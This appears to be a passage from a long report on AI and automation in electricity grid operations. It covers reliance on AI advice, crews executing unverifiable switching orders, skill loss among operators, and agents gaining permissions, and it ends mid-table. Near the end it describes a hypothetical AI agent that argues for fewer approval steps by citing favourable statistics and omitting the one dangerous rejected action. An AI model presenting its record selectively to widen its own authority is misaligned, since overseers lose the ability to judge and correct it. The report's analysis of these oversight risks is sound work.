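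A grid operator cannot see the equipment directly and relies on screens. A screen might show a closed breaker beside a line that is carrying no power. Each symbol looks normal by itself, so an operator notices the problem only by considering them together. During an alarm flood, an operator who is also deciding whether to approve a switching plan may be unable to do that.

### People also reject good advice

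Over-reliance gets more attention than under-reliance, partly because it is easier to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as relying on a system beyond its capabilities, for example by accepting wrong output. They used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a case only if all three labelled it as one where people had relied on an AI system without adequate checks. The number of such cases grew between 2015 and 2025, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

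An incident database is a poor place to look for under-reliance, the opposite error, in which people ignore correct advice. If a lawyer files a brief with six citations invented by a chatbot, as in one case Ibrahim and colleagues mention, the chatbot's role is obvious. But if an operator ignores a correct warning and a transformer fails, the report will probably describe an equipment failure or a human mistake. The labels can therefore show that over-reliance is common among known incidents, but not that it does more harm than under-reliance.

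Controlled studies can count how often people fail to use correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Both errors were rare, but under-reliance was more common. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone.

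The players had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. When people and agents disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest AI confidence score did little better than chance. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents backed the team's own wrong answer. That figure must cover a much narrower set of cases than the 3.9%. An operator with two advisory programs could make the same mistake by treating agreement from one as confirmation and dismissing the other.

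The tournament also tested what people do when an AI can act without approval. On other questions, an agent could buzz in and answer on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence an agent for the rest of a game, and eight of the nine did better by doing so than they would have by leaving their agents on.

Compared with the best possible choice, 73% of these decisions to silence an agent came too late and 18% too early. The late decisions may reflect less over-reliance than this suggests, because the comparison assumes perfect foresight. Some delay is unavoidable, since a team usually has to see an agent get something wrong before it has a reason to silence it. Moray and Inagaki raise a similar objection, that an error compared with perfection may be a reasonable decision given what the person knew. The early decisions were rarer but further from the ideal,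 by almost ten questions in a round of twenty.

The players' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% as they practiced over the rounds, perhaps helped by quick feedback that maintenance planners usually lack. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Better agents would give less wrong advice and more correct advice, so rejecting correct advice might do more harm than following wrong advice.

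Higher average accuracy would help people less if they couldn't predict where the remaining errors fall. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled with some simpler tasks, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. With a human colleague, skill at hard problems is good evidence of skill at easy ones. An operator who judged an AI assistant the same way might check its difficult network analysis but accept its count of open breakers without checking.

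### When deferring is the better policy

Sometimes the best policy is to do what the system says without checking. In Skitka's experiment, a student who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right. Students without an aid averaged about 84, and students who had both the aid and perfect instruments to check it against averaged about 89.

A student who always followed the gauges and the map could in principle have scored 100, so blindly obeying the aid was not the best they could do. Counting correct responses also treats all 100 events as equally important. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right than students who worked alone, but about 6 fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. If each mistake on those 12 had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid.

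Reviewers also make mistakes, which the cost-of-checking formula ignores. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the wrong ones but also rejects 50 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 70 mistakes (20 wrong recommendations accepted and 50 correct ones rejected), compared with 50 if no one had reviewed them.

If the system is less accurate and 200 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an equally skilled reviewer catches 120 of them and wrongly rejects about 42 correct ones, which leaves about 122 mistakes instead of 200. This reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only when the system's error rate is above about 8%.

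Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If accepting a bad switching plan costs $100,000 and rejecting a good one costs $5,000 in delay, the reviewer reduces the total loss from $5 million to $2.25 million even in the first case. For routine inspections, where the two mistakes might cost about the same, the utility would do better to let the software decide.

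Deferring makes most sense when the system is more accurate than the reviewer in the conditions at hand and the reviewer has no information that the system lacks. The scenario students followed this rule when the researchers told them how reliable each source was. Real operators have to estimate each source's reliability themselves. An operator who follows the software against a single odd reading is not necessarily biased, because the reading may come from a broken sensor.

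## How field crews come to follow orders they cannot verify

Control room operators can compare the software's advice with other readings, but the technicians who carry out the resulting orders usually can't, because they see little beyond the equipment in front of them. This was true long before AI, and utilities designed their procedures around it.

### A switching order, step by step

Suppose a crew needs a line dead to replace a damaged insulator. *Clearance Procedures for District Employees*, from Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, requires the crew to have a "clearance", which is permission to work on equipment that the utility has disconnected and tagged.

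1. The crew asks for the clearance, normally 48 hours ahead.
2. A system operator in the control room writes a switching order that lists the steps in sequence.
3. The operator gives the order over a recorded radio channel. The technician repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct.
4. The technician opens the switch, checks by eye that all three blades have separated, locks it open if possible and hangs a safety tag on it.
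5. The technician reports which switches are open and tagged, and the operator issues the clearance.
6. The crew tests the line for voltage, connects it to the ground and starts work.
7. When the work is done, the crew removes the grounds and reports that everyone is clear. The operator then orders the tags off and the line back on.

Each check catches a particular kind of mistake:

| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
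|---|---|---|
| Repeat-back | The technician heard "241" instead of "214" | The operator chose the wrong switch |
| Looking at the blades | The switch jammed halfway | The switch should have stayed closed |
| Voltage test | The line is still live from another source | Opening the line has overloaded its neighbour |
| Grounding | Nothing, but it protects the crew if the line becomes live again | Any flaw in the plan |

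Suppose two lines supply a town and one is already out of service, but the control room's records show it as working. The operator orders a crew to open the switch on the other line. The technician repeats the order correctly, opens the right switch, finds no voltage and grounds the line. The crew is safe and every check has succeeded, but the town has lost power because both lines are now out of service.

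The people who write and review an order mostly settle whether it makes sense before the crew hears it. But crews sometimes find evidence that the reasoning is wrong. If a switch is not in the position the order specifies, Snohomish's technicians must stop until the operator approves continuing. A switch in the wrong position may mean that the whole plan is based on wrong information about the network. Technicians can catch such an error only at the switches on the order, though, and in the town example the faulty record concerned a different line.

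Snohomish PUD gives crews more freedom where they can see more of the circuit. They need no operator's order to switch an overhead branch line with a single source of power. Under the utility's *Field Clearances*, the lead employee patrols the line to confirm where the power comes from and finds a visible gap in the circuit, so the crew can check most of what matters for itself. Field staff also have a say when a circuit has tripped and nobody can patrol all of it. According to *Operating Authority*, the operator and the field staff must agree before either closes the circuit again.

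### The duty to comply and the right to refuse

Companies on the North American grid have little freedom to reject an order just because they doubt the reasoning behind it. NERC's reliability standard *TOP-001-6* requires power station operators and local distribution companies to comply with each operating instruction from the organisation that runs their transmission network. They are exempt only if they physically can't carry out the instruction or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that can't comply must tell the issuer and be able to show auditors a copy of the requirement that the instruction would have broken.

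This strictness makes sense because an instruction to cut off demand, which might have contained the 2003 blackout, has to take effect quickly. A distribution company that first repeated the regional study might finish after the power had gone out.

A companion standard, NERC's *COM-002-4*, requires the receiver of a spoken, person-to-person instruction of this kind to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, or ask to hear it again. Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 296-45-335*) is stricter about switching orders. The system operator must give them directly to the employee in charge of the switch, who repeats them word for word. The NERC standard does not require crews to repeat back written instructions, so a crew that receives one on a tablet could begin work without anyone checking that they had understood it.

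Individual technicians get their protection from workplace safety law rather than from NERC's standards, which bind companies. Rule 1910.269 from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, covers power line and substation work and requires employers to make sure that crews test a disconnected line for voltage and, in most cases, ground it. Another OSHA regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, protects workers who refuse a task in good faith because of a real danger of death or serious injury. The danger must be one a reasonable person would recognise, there must be too little time to call in an inspector, and the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to fix it.

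Workers can still be punished for refusing a dangerous order. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and gave them written reprimands. Their case reached the Supreme Court, which upheld the regulation protecting such refusals in 1980, more than five years later.

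The regulation would not help a technician who is safe but thinks an order will black out a hospital. That technician has to rely on the employer's own rules. Snohomish's are fairly broad. If the operator or the employee has reason to believe that further switching "would be improper", the operator must stop and resolve the problem. The rule covers more than danger to the crew, but it depends on having a system operator to talk to.

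### When software issues the order

The duty to comply may not cover an order that comes straight from software. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command "by operating personnel" responsible for running the grid in real time, a definition reproduced in Snohomish PUD's *Communications*. Read literally, that excludes a program. But if a dispatcher reads the program's plan over the radio, it becomes an operating instruction, and the company that receives it must comply even if the dispatcher barely looked at the plan.

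A crew that gets its orders from software loses a dispatcher it could question. Suppose a technician reports that switch 214 is already open. A dispatcher might remember that another crew opened it that morning and forgot to report it, or might call that crew to ask. A language model could also give a reasonable explanation, but if it relies on the same record that produced the faulty order, its explanation adds no evidence that the order is safe.

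Repeat-back also loses part of its value when software does the listening. *基于机器学习的电力系统操作票语音指令识别的应用研究* (陆, 汪 and colleagues, 2024) describes software from a Shanghai utility that listens while a worker repeats each switching command twice, and proceeds only if both repetitions are correct. This should catch a worker who has misread the command, perhaps more reliably than a tired dispatcher would. But a dispatcher who hears "open 214" may realise that they meant 241, while software that compares the worker's words with the written command would find a match.

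The crew also loses a known person who is responsible for the order. Snohomish requires people on the radio to identify themselves by name, and the operator normally accepts the release of a clearance only from the employee who received it. If that employee has to leave, the replacement must obtain a new clearance in their own name. A utility could preserve some of this accountability by naming an engineer on each shift who is responsible for the software's orders, if that engineer has the time and authority to cancel one.

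The physical checks don't depend on who issued the order. A technician can still look at the blades, test for voltage and ground the line. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, suggests training staff to check AI output this way. Crews can also keep the right to stop work, but that right is useful only if the software cannot carry out the remaining steps remotely while the technician waits for an answer.

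### Automated switching orders in China

Some of the clearest public examples of AI in switching orders come from China. Most of the accounts rely on what utility staff told newspapers, so they are better evidence of how companies use the systems than of how well the systems work.

In Jiaxing, near Shanghai, a dispatch assistant called Qihang can produce a switching ticket, the written list of steps for a switching operation, with one click. It can also make phone calls with an AI voice and send out work orders automatically, according to China Daily (2025). Dispatchers still make decisions with its help, but some crews there may already be receiving their work orders from software.

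More often, the software works out the plan and a person gives the order. In Hangzhou, an AI system suggests ways to relieve overloaded equipment. Dispatchers issue instructions based on its plans, according to a shift leader interviewed in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026). This saves at least half an hour over working out a plan by hand. A crew on the radio hears the same dispatcher as before and cannot tell whether that person spent half an hour thinking about the order.

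Shenzhen has also automated the review of switching tickets. A dispatcher used to take about 30 minutes to review one, and a model called Lingxi now takes under 20 seconds, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). This change could affect crews more than faster planning does, because review is one of the few points at which anyone tests an order's reasoning. The software might well be better at it, since a program can compare every step with every safety rule and doesn't get tired on a night shift. But the reported gain is in speed, with no figures for how many faulty tickets Lingxi or the dispatchers miss.

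Chinese researchers are also working on software that would both write and check a ticket. *基于人工智能的变电站倒闸智能防误技术研究与应用* combines a map of the equipment with the safety rules and uses machine learning to find a switching sequence that follows the rules. Any error in the map would carry over into the sequence, as with other checks that share the system's data.

Other utilities have kept more checks. Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, began a trial of a dispatch agent in February 2026. *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* (李, 2026) reports that each instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a person, and that the system keeps a full log. In Sichuan, an independent system must cross-check the core calculations for dispatch and electricity trading, according to *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (卢, 2026).

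People in the industry expect staff to keep control of key dispatch decisions for a long time, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026). The same article describes a model for a group of hydro, wind and solar plants, whose tasks include helping with work permits and switching tickets. If companies don't count routine tickets as key decisions, software could take over most of the orders that crews receive while staff still control the decisions that companies do count as key.

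The newspapers quote dispatchers, managers and academics, but none of the technicians who carry out the orders. This makes it hard to tell whether crews know which orders began with software, or what happens when they object to one.

In the United States, AI has more often entered crews' work by ranking equipment for maintenance. A crew that inspects a transformer can look for leaks and test the oil, but it can't tell whether another transformer needed the visit more. As with any preventive repair, the crew may also never learn whether its visit was useful.

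### How workers respond to an algorithm's instructions

There is little public research on how utility crews respond to opaque recommendations, so the best evidence comes from other trades. It suggests that workers' responses depend heavily on what they know and on the consequences they face for refusing.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouse workers at Alibaba. Software told the workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. The workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and these departures increased packing time. Some did so because they had information the software lacked and found a better solution, and others because they found the instructions too complicated to follow exactly.

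The researchers then trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The software improved because the company learned from the cases where workers didn't follow its instructions. A utility could learn in the same way from the jobs its crews reject, which they might do because the access road has flooded or the software lists the wrong transformer model.

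Workers are less open about disagreeing when they can be punished for refusing. In *Working with Machines*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. Drivers had only seconds to accept a trip, and those who turned down too many risked losing access to the app. Some avoided unwanted trips by switching off the app's driver mode, which didn't count as a refusal. Drivers could therefore dislike many of their assignments and still have high acceptance rates. If a utility penalised crews for refusing jobs, some might similarly avoid them by falsely reporting obstacles such as locked gates.

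Doctors have much more freedom than field crews to ignore a machine. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three departments of a US hospital where radiologists used AI tools that didn't explain their results. The results often differed from the radiologists' first opinions. Radiologists in only one department consistently took the results into account in their final judgments, and they worked to understand how the results related to their own opinions. The AI had little influence in the other two departments.

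Field crews probably resemble the drivers more than the radiologists. A radiologist can see the scan and has the authority to overrule the AI, while a technician with a switching order sees only a small part of the evidence and works for an employer that must normally comply with the order. But a crew can usually call someone, and many utility workers have a union, whereas the drivers dealt mainly with an app.

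The cost of stopping can also look larger to a supervisor than it is. Suppose a crew of four stops for an hour to query an order, at $150 per person, and a wrong switching operation would cost $500,000. The $600 delay is worthwhile if the chance that the order is wrong is above about 1 in 830. If 1 stop in 100 catches an error, 100 stops cost $60,000 and save $500,000. Yet a supervisor who judges each stop by its result would see 99 pointless delays, and might discourage the crew from making the stop that would catch the error.

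### Who gets the blame

Crews may also follow a doubtful order because they expect to be blamed if they refuse and turn out to be wrong. But following it doesn't always protect them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a nearby human who had little control over it. That person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver.

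One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved maintenance workers as well as control room staff. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. A relief valve then stuck open. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that were still helping.

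Early news coverage blamed human error. The workers and operators did make mistakes, but the coverage left out the people who had made those mistakes more likely. It later emerged that workers had been following directions to cut corners when testing the valves and documenting the tests, to save time and money. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor, even though the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks.

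Elish also discusses a case in which the nearest human mostly escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so some technicians gave another. Their only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain. The press also didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

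A crew that carries out a faulty order with no visible sign of trouble is in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians and could reasonably hope for the same treatment. At the other extreme, a technician who finds a switch in the wrong position and continues without calling anyone deserves some of the blame, whoever wrote the order. Elish's idea fits best in between, when a crew is short of time, knows that managers dislike delays, and has only a weak hint of trouble, which will look much clearer after an accident.

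The nearest human is sometimes the dispatcher who approved the software's plan, and much of the blame may then fall on the dispatcher. The crew is more likely to be blamed if the utility removes that approval step and sends orders straight to the field.

Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs, and there seems to be no public case yet of a utility crew taking the blame for an AI system's order.

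Records could matter as much as attitudes. Snohomish records the radio and telephone lines it uses for switching. If an operator orders a crew to open the wrong switch, the recording can show that the technician repeated the order correctly and followed it. But if software wrote the order, investigators might know to the minute when the technician opened the switch but little about why the software ordered it.

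## How operators lose the ability to take over

A utility that lets software dispatch generators or write switching orders usually expects people to take over if the software fails. This manual fallback requires the people, skills, tools and time to run the process without the software. All four can shrink during years when the software works well and nobody needs them.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators in process plants lose the ability to take over. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Suppose the operators in a control room clear 200 overloads a year by hand, and software then takes over all but the 4 it can't solve. If five crews share the shifts, each crew averages less than one overload a year to practise on, and the remaining overloads are probably harder than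 most of the original 200.

Something has usually gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge points out that automation tends to produce the opposite. Operators who have spent a long time only watching a process lose their feel for how far and how fast to adjust it. They may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, which adds to their work because they must then counteract their own corrections. They may also be unable to tell whether the oscillation comes from the original fault or from those corrections.

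### Losing track of the situation

Taking over also requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Even an operator with 30 years' experience lacks it when they arrive in the control room. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

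An operator who takes over from failed software needs to understand the situation first, but may not have time. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and switching takes 2 minutes. An operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation has 3 minutes left to choose a remedy. An operator who needs 30 minutes has to act without understanding it.

Automation can also hide the early signs of a problem by compensating for them, an effect Bainbridge calls camouflage. If a power station's output slips by 5 megawatts a minute, automatic generation control raises output elsewhere and frequency stays normal. After 40 minutes it has used up 200 megawatts of reserve. If that was all the reserve available, frequency starts to fall and the operator has none left to correct it. An operator balancing the grid by hand would have noticed much earlier, because they would have had to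 keep asking for more power. With automatic control, the operator would also notice if they thought to check the reserve.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects awareness, using students who did a navigation task with an expert system. The arrangements ranged from no help, through advice and approval, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and the students had to make the decisions themselves. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Students who had worked with full automation reported the data about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant for the task.

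The students had no other task, so competing work can't explain the result, though it largely explains why people miss faults on a gauge. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working something out to passively taking it in. The loss also depended on how much control people kept. By that reasoning, an operator who compares several switching plans and picks one should be better prepared for a failure than one who answers yes or no to a single plan. Nobody seems to have tested this in a grid control room.

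### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Christopher Wickens, one of the psychologists who divided automation into four stages, calls the wider pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Automating more of the work improves results while the system works but makes them worse when it fails.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is

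τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. τ is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 if it got worse with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
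| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, though the one for workload is of borderline statistical significance. But τ measures only the direction and consistency of an effect. The researchers gave two degrees of automation different ranks whenever the difference was statistically significant, so a two-second delay could count as much as a two-minute delay.

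They also found a steeper trade-off between systems that only analyse information and systems that select an action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. The average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this holds on the grid, the move from contingency analysis to a recommended remedy matters more than the move from one kind of analysis to another. The evidence justifies investigating the boundary further, but it is a weak basis for a design rule.

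Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of the 18 experiments used students on simple laboratory tasks, and only four used other participants. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, made it worse in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

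Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. They ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. In each scenario a valve failed to close. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the fault changed measurably.

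Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A crew with more help from a working system might well handle a broken valve better, but that would be little evidence of what the crew would do if the system itself failed or gave wrong instructions.

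They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a serious weakness, because the experiment's most surprising result may partly reflect how well the crews knew the plant. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault. The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation.

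The experiment found no effect, but its sample was too small to rule out one that a utility would care about. Suppose more automation doubled the share of crews that mishandled the fault, from 20% to 40%. Among eight crews, that would mean about two failures with little automation and three with a lot, a difference that could easily be chance.

Each side has stronger evidence for a different kind of failure. If a storm brings down lines while the restoration software keeps working, the equipment has failed but the automation hasn't, as in the nuclear simulator. In that case there is no strong reason to expect operators to cope worse because the software does more. If the restoration software itself crashes during the storm, the laboratory experiments are closer to the situation, even though they mostly used students. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect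 applies to complex workplaces.

Automation can be worth using even if it erodes operators' skills. Suppose software restores power five minutes sooner after each of 300 faults a year, saving 1,500 minutes. Once a year it fails, and out-of-practice operators take three hours longer to restore power than they once would have. The net saving is still 1,320 minutes. But if the failure happens in a storm that cuts off ten times as many customers as a typical fault, the three-hour delay is equivalent to 1,800 minutes of a typical outage, and customers would have been better off without the software.

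### Losing the skill

An operator can recover awareness within about half an hour but may need months of practice to rebuild a lost skill. Paying attention doesn't fully protect a skill, since a person could follow everything the dispatch software does all day and still forget how to dispatch a grid without it. Most simulator experiments can't detect this loss because they last only hours or days.

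Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI after the clinics introduced it, so the researchers could compare their unaided detection rates before and after.

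| Period | AI used | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), meaning that the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

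The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The doctors found fewer adenomas after the clinics introduced AI, even when they had its help, which suggests that the patients or working conditions may have changed. The number of colonoscopies also rose by 74%, and busier doctors may look less carefully. A comparison with similar clinics that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations.

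Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and so looked less actively when it was off. This habit would harm patients just as much as a real loss of skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

The two kinds of loss are also hard to separate in accidents. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew responded inappropriately. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, uses the crash to show that skills shaped by automation can be fragile when the automation stops, but warns against blaming the crash on automation bias alone. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings.

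People connected with control rooms have predicted that operators will lose skills, but there seem to be no published measurements of this from the grid. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people connected with Nordic grid, hydroelectric and nuclear control rooms, and on a questionnaire answered by 15 operators at transmission companies. Many interviewees feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who lose their skills. One, from a transmission company, expected an "even bigger challenge when something goes wrong and we have to step in".

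The same person observed that operators currently get much of their training on the job, because they still make the decisions. If a computer makes the decisions, the company loses that training and would have to add formal training to replace it, at a time when managers might expect automation to save money.

For now, though, operators' work may be getting more active. An interviewee from hydroelectric power told Svensson that operators had shifted from monitoring towards action over the past ten to twenty years, because wind and solar power had made the grid more volatile. Automation that takes over an overloaded operator's routine tasks could even protect the skills that matter, if the operator spends the time saved on difficult problems. That seems less likely if the company uses that time to cut staff.

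People who check software's work can also lose their skills. Stein is concerned with nuclear safety reviewers who get an AI's analysis before doing their own. An organisation could continue to review as many documents as before while its staff lose the ability to find the AI's mistakes. Stein argues from other industries, because regulators have hardly begun to use AI this way. But the argument applies equally to dispatchers who stop reviewing switching tickets because software can review them in 20 seconds. After several years, the utility might be unable to find anyone who could tell whether the software was still reviewing them well.

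### Why authority is hard to take back

People who once did a job by hand eventually leave. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. If 7% of a control room's staff leave each year, fewer than half of those who ran the grid by hand will still be there after ten years. The first few failures may go well because enough of these operators remain, and this may give managers too much confidence that staff can take over manually in later ones.

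Some of the jobs may also be gone. If a utility's maintenance software makes 40 recommendations per working day and a planner can properly assess 8, the utility needs five planners to review them all. Once the software issues work orders directly, the utility might keep one planner to deal with complaints. To restore the approval step, it would have to hire and train four more, and until then the remaining planner could review only a fifth of the recommendations.

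Tools disappear as well. A utility may stop updating a paper network diagram or paying for an old program that nobody opens. Bainbridge warned that operators highly practised with computer displays could lose them in an emergency, and favoured wiring the main readings directly to separate displays. Some of the nuclear specialists Svensson interviewed wanted to keep analogue equipment as a backup for digital controls. Such equipment costs money every year and is easy to cut because its removal has no visible effect until something fails.

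The ability to take over may be hardest to recover when automation has let an organisation take on more work than people could do, because the organisation then depends on the automation to do it. Suppose a grid operator needs to adjust 10,000 megawatts of generation. With 20 power stations of 500 megawatts each, an engineer who spends two minutes on each telephone call can reach them all in 40 minutes. With 2,000 batteries of 5 megawatts each, the calls would take about 67 hours.

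Nordic transmission companies are going through a version of this change. Svensson reports that they have mostly activated one type of reserve power by telephone, and that software is taking over this task as trading periods shrink from 60 minutes to 15. A day will then have 96 periods instead of 24, so an operator who returned to the telephone after a software failure would have four times as many to manage.

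Britain's air traffic control service, NATS, found out how little traffic it could handle manually on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. Its flight-planning system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed two navigation points with the same code, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The software couldn't work out which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it shut down rather than risk giving controllers wrong information. The backup system, which ran the same software, then received the same plan and shut down less than a minute after the plan first arrived.

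Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. According to the independent review commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, they could process about 60 an hour, while the automatic system could handle several hundred. If 300 plans arrived every hour, the backlog would grow by 240 an hour, or by 180 with twice the staff. NATS therefore had to restrict the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

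NATS had some time to prevent this, because the system held about four hours of flight data. But the engineer on call was at home, couldn't fully restart the system remotely, and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS took more than four hours to ask the software's manufacturer for help. NATS's fallback was short of people and expertise as well as manual capacity.

Yet it worked as a safety measure. Controllers kept aircraft apart, and flights NATS couldn't handle stayed on the ground. A manual fallback doesn't have to match the automation's output if the organisation can safely do less for a while. A grid operator can sometimes do this too, for example by telephoning a few large power stations, holding more reserve and accepting a more expensive dispatch. But electricity customers can't wait in a queue as aircraft can. If the operator can't adjust supply fast enough by hand,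 it may have to cut some customers off to reduce the work.

Losing the fallback also strengthens the case for leaving the software in charge. When a utility first hands a task to software, it can compare the software with practised operators. Ten years later, operators who have never done the task will probably do it worse than their predecessors, so the software looks better even if it hasn't improved. The utility then has a real reason not to take the task back, because trying might cause more failures than it prevents. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators still knew how to run the process, and managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them from switching it to manual.

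## AI agents and requests for wider permissions

To take authority back from software, a utility first has to know what the software can do. An engineer can list every action a relay or restoration scheme can take. An AI agent's possible actions are much harder to list. An agent is a program built around a language model, and it pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as databases, simulators, email and control systems.

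An agent's remit depends on its credentials, which are the accounts and keys that give it access to systems, and its instructions, which are text telling it what to do with that access. If an agent is instructed only to read breaker positions but uses an engineer's account, it can also open breakers, and the utility is relying on it to follow its instructions.

An agent can also combine tools. If it can read the crew calendar and send messages, it can redirect crews, even if nobody meant it to. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 tools make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. A manager who approves each tool separately has probably thought about very few of these pairs.

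An agent can also argue for its own proposals. Suppose it writes that it waited for approval 40 times last month, that operators approved 39 of those requests, and that customers would have got their power back sooner if it hadn't had to ask. All of this could be true, but the agent might leave out that the one rejected action would have blacked out a suburb. The agent chooses the evidence and may present it well. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing.

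### From reading to standing approval

An agent that helps with planned outages might gain permissions in this order:

| Permission | What the agent can do | What people still do | Why the utility might go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read access | Read alarms, outage plans and crew calendars | Write and send every order | Staff keep retyping its summaries into forms |
| Drafting | Write a switching order | Correct the order and send it | Most drafts go out unchanged |
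| Acting with approval | Send the order once an operator clicks "yes" | Approve each order | The prompts interrupt other work |
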